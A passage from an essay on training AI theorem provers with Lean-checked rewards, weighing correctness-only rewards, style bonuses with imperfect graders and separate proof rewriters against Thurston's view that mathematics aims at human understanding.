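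Van de Velde's answer applies to training too. If the goal is a system that settles theorems, the argument for rewarding correctness alone is strong. Idrissi cares most about concepts and explanations, but thinks that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable even when the proof isn't illuminating.

The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, are an example. In September 2026 OpenAI announced solutions that blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Avigad and Buzzard's group considers the written proof mostly incomprehensible, but says there now seems to be little doubt about the result because a Lean proof came with it. For a system with this goal, relying on brute force is a problem only if it limits what the system can prove. Developers can measure that by testing the system on new problems and altered versions of old ones, with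 many attempts at each, and they don't need to judge proofs by taste.

Training proofs need to offer something different if the goal is to improve a model's ordinary reasoning. Most reasoning takes place without a proof assistant, as Rute pointed out in his reply to GasStationManager, and a model that has learned to rely on nlinarith for the difficult step can't do so in an essay or a medical question. The habit of looking for structure, breaking a problem into parts, or noticing that two problems are alike could carry over.

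*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* gives one reason to doubt that rewarding correct results is enough to teach this. Checking only whether the final decision was right did no better than chance at ranking a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one, with an error rate of 50.4%. Lean is much stricter because it checks every step, but it still can't rank one valid proof above another.

For this second goal, the method of proof matters more than the theorem. Some training proofs can still be inelegant, because a long calculation can teach care and a model that never learned to work through cases would reason badly. Developers would want proofs by several methods. They would also want to test the model's reasoning outside Lean, since a higher score on Lean problems could come entirely from better use of tactics.

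### Thurston and the debate of 2026

A third goal is mathematics that people can understand. Its classic defense is William Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). Thurston, a geometer who had won the Fields Medal, thought the question to start with was how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems.

His best-known example is the four-color theorem, which says that any map on a plane can be colored with four colors so that neighboring regions differ. Appel and Haken proved it with a massive computer calculation, which was controversial. Thurston thought that few people doubted the result, and that they wanted to understand it as well as know it was true. He compared this to people printing out the first 10,000 primes and then realizing that they didn't want a list.

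He also described how formalizing an idea can lose part of it. One can think of a derivative as a slope, a rate of change, the best linear approximation to a function, or what one sees by viewing its graph under stronger and stronger microscopes. The differences between these ways of thinking start to disappear once people translate them into precise definitions, and a reward based on Lean can only score what remains in the formal version.

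Thurston's experience complicates the case for rewarding insight, because it shows that an insightful proof isn't enough if nobody explains it. As a young man he quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Within a few years, people were leaving the field and advising students to stay away, though Thurston thought interesting questions remained. His papers assumed background that few readers had, and people wanted to understand the subject for themselves, not just receive answers. His proofs were full of ideas, but most readers couldn't follow them.

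When he later studied three-dimensional spaces, he put far more effort into communication. He sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Readers told him the notes were inspiring, but that a seminar could spend three weeks working out a single passage.

*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people often quote Thurston without mentioning that his essay was a reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticized speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn replied that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful about generalizing from his own experience, because he might understand a subject well enough through informal channels when others might need more. Thurston himself called the effort to formalize mathematics by computer very worthwhile, though he thought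 formal proofs were out of reach at the time and mostly irrelevant.

In 2026 they are neither, and the essay is at the center of a new debate. Tao breaks problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, communicating it, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the definitive theory of the field. A proof-checked reward covers only the first two. He thinks a proof that no human can properly explain should count as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. In *Mathematical Understanding*, Jeremy Avigad (2026) likewise argues that mathematics aims at understanding as well as true statements. In *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, Andrew Ng (2026) wants to redefine the profession around human understanding and change how mathematicians earn credit.

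In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results Lean has checked, but considers that belief basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the proof and convinced himself.

Critics on social media accuse mathematicians of moving the goalposts now that AI can prove hard theorems. Xena's post on grief grants that a few years ago many mathematicians would have agreed that the biggest prizes went to whoever proved the hardest theorems. But it rejects the charge, because experts have long known that prize-winning work also brings new understanding. Thurston's essay supports this, since he wrote it three decades before current models. Bessis's account of the profession supports the critics better. He quotes Hardy's view that explaining mathematics is work for second-rate minds, and he describes an unwritten code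 that gave definitions no credit. Mathematicians may have valued understanding all along, but they mostly rewarded theorems, much as developers do when they train provers with Lean.

Avigad and Buzzard's group praises OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, because both contributed to understanding and other mathematicians built on them. The debate is therefore not simply between people for and against AI.

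### Correctness alone, a style reward or a separate rewriter

Rewarding correctness alone is the simplest option and suits a system meant to settle theorems. Its weakness is that it does nothing to discourage brute force if brute force is easier to formalize.

A style term could push back, and the two-style model shows how strong it would have to be. Suppose an accepted proof earns 1, plus a bonus of s if a grader judges it insightful. With a perfect grader, brute force earns p_A per attempt on average and insight earns p_B(1 + s). These are equal when

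s = p_A/p_B − 1.

If Lean accepts brute-force proofs three times as often as insightful ones, as in the invented example, the bonus has to be twice the reward for a correct proof. At the ratio of 1.05 estimated from ProofRank's prose proofs, a bonus of 5% of that reward is enough.

Graders make mistakes, which raises the price. If a grader is right with probability g about both styles, brute-force proofs also collect the bonus some of the time, and the two styles earn the same when

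p_A(1 + (1 − g)s) = p_B(1 + gs).

| Accuracy of the grader | Bonus needed at a ratio of 1.05 | Bonus needed at a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05 | 2 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 10 |
| 75% | 0.10 | No bonus is large enough |

At 75% accuracy and a ratio of 3, brute force produces three times as many accepted proofs as insight, but each is only a third as likely to earn the bonus, so the two approaches earn the same number of bonuses. This is a realistic concern, since Caldwell's best grader of Mathlib code was right only about 80% of the time.

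Even with a perfect grader, a bonus above 2 would push the model toward insight until Lean accepted only 18% of its attempts, instead of the 54% it could reach with brute force. Practice might raise the 18%, but a developer who mainly wants theorems would be giving up many proofs for style. In prose, where the accuracy gap between the two styles appears small, a modest bonus could shift the style with little loss of accuracy. A style term therefore looks more promising for training ordinary reasoning than for training a Lean prover.

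Using a separate model to rewrite proofs doesn't affect the prover's success rate. The rewriter can spend more time on each proof, and Lean can check that the new version still proves the same statement. This approach suits mathematics meant for people, as long as the rewriter is allowed to change the plan of a proof and is given a better goal than shortening it.

Current models may also need explicit instructions to reorganize anything. Gyevnár and DeDeo replayed the histories of nine large Lean collaborations. At each point, they asked an AI agent to take the next step and compared its changes with what people had done. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2.

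People removed old definitions between 8 and 86 times as often as the agents did. The agents mostly filled gaps marked "sorry", a Lean keyword that lets an unfinished proof compile. Definitions with such a gap accounted for 59% to 92% of the agents' modifications, compared with 19% of people's. The agents also tended to avoid the densely connected middle of a project, where intermediate lemmas link basic facts to the main theorems.

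Filling gaps is a reasonable response to such a vague request, so the experiment doesn't show that the models can't reorganize a proof when asked. The agents also favored proofs that a language model scored as surprising, and their edits made those proofs more typical. Such edits may help if clutter made the proof surprising, but they could also remove an unusual idea.

The rewriter's output can go back into the prover's training data, which would combine two of the remedies. For readers, Tao's rule of thumb for publication suggests judging the rewritten proof by whether a mathematician who has studied it can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, rather than by its length or a grader's score.
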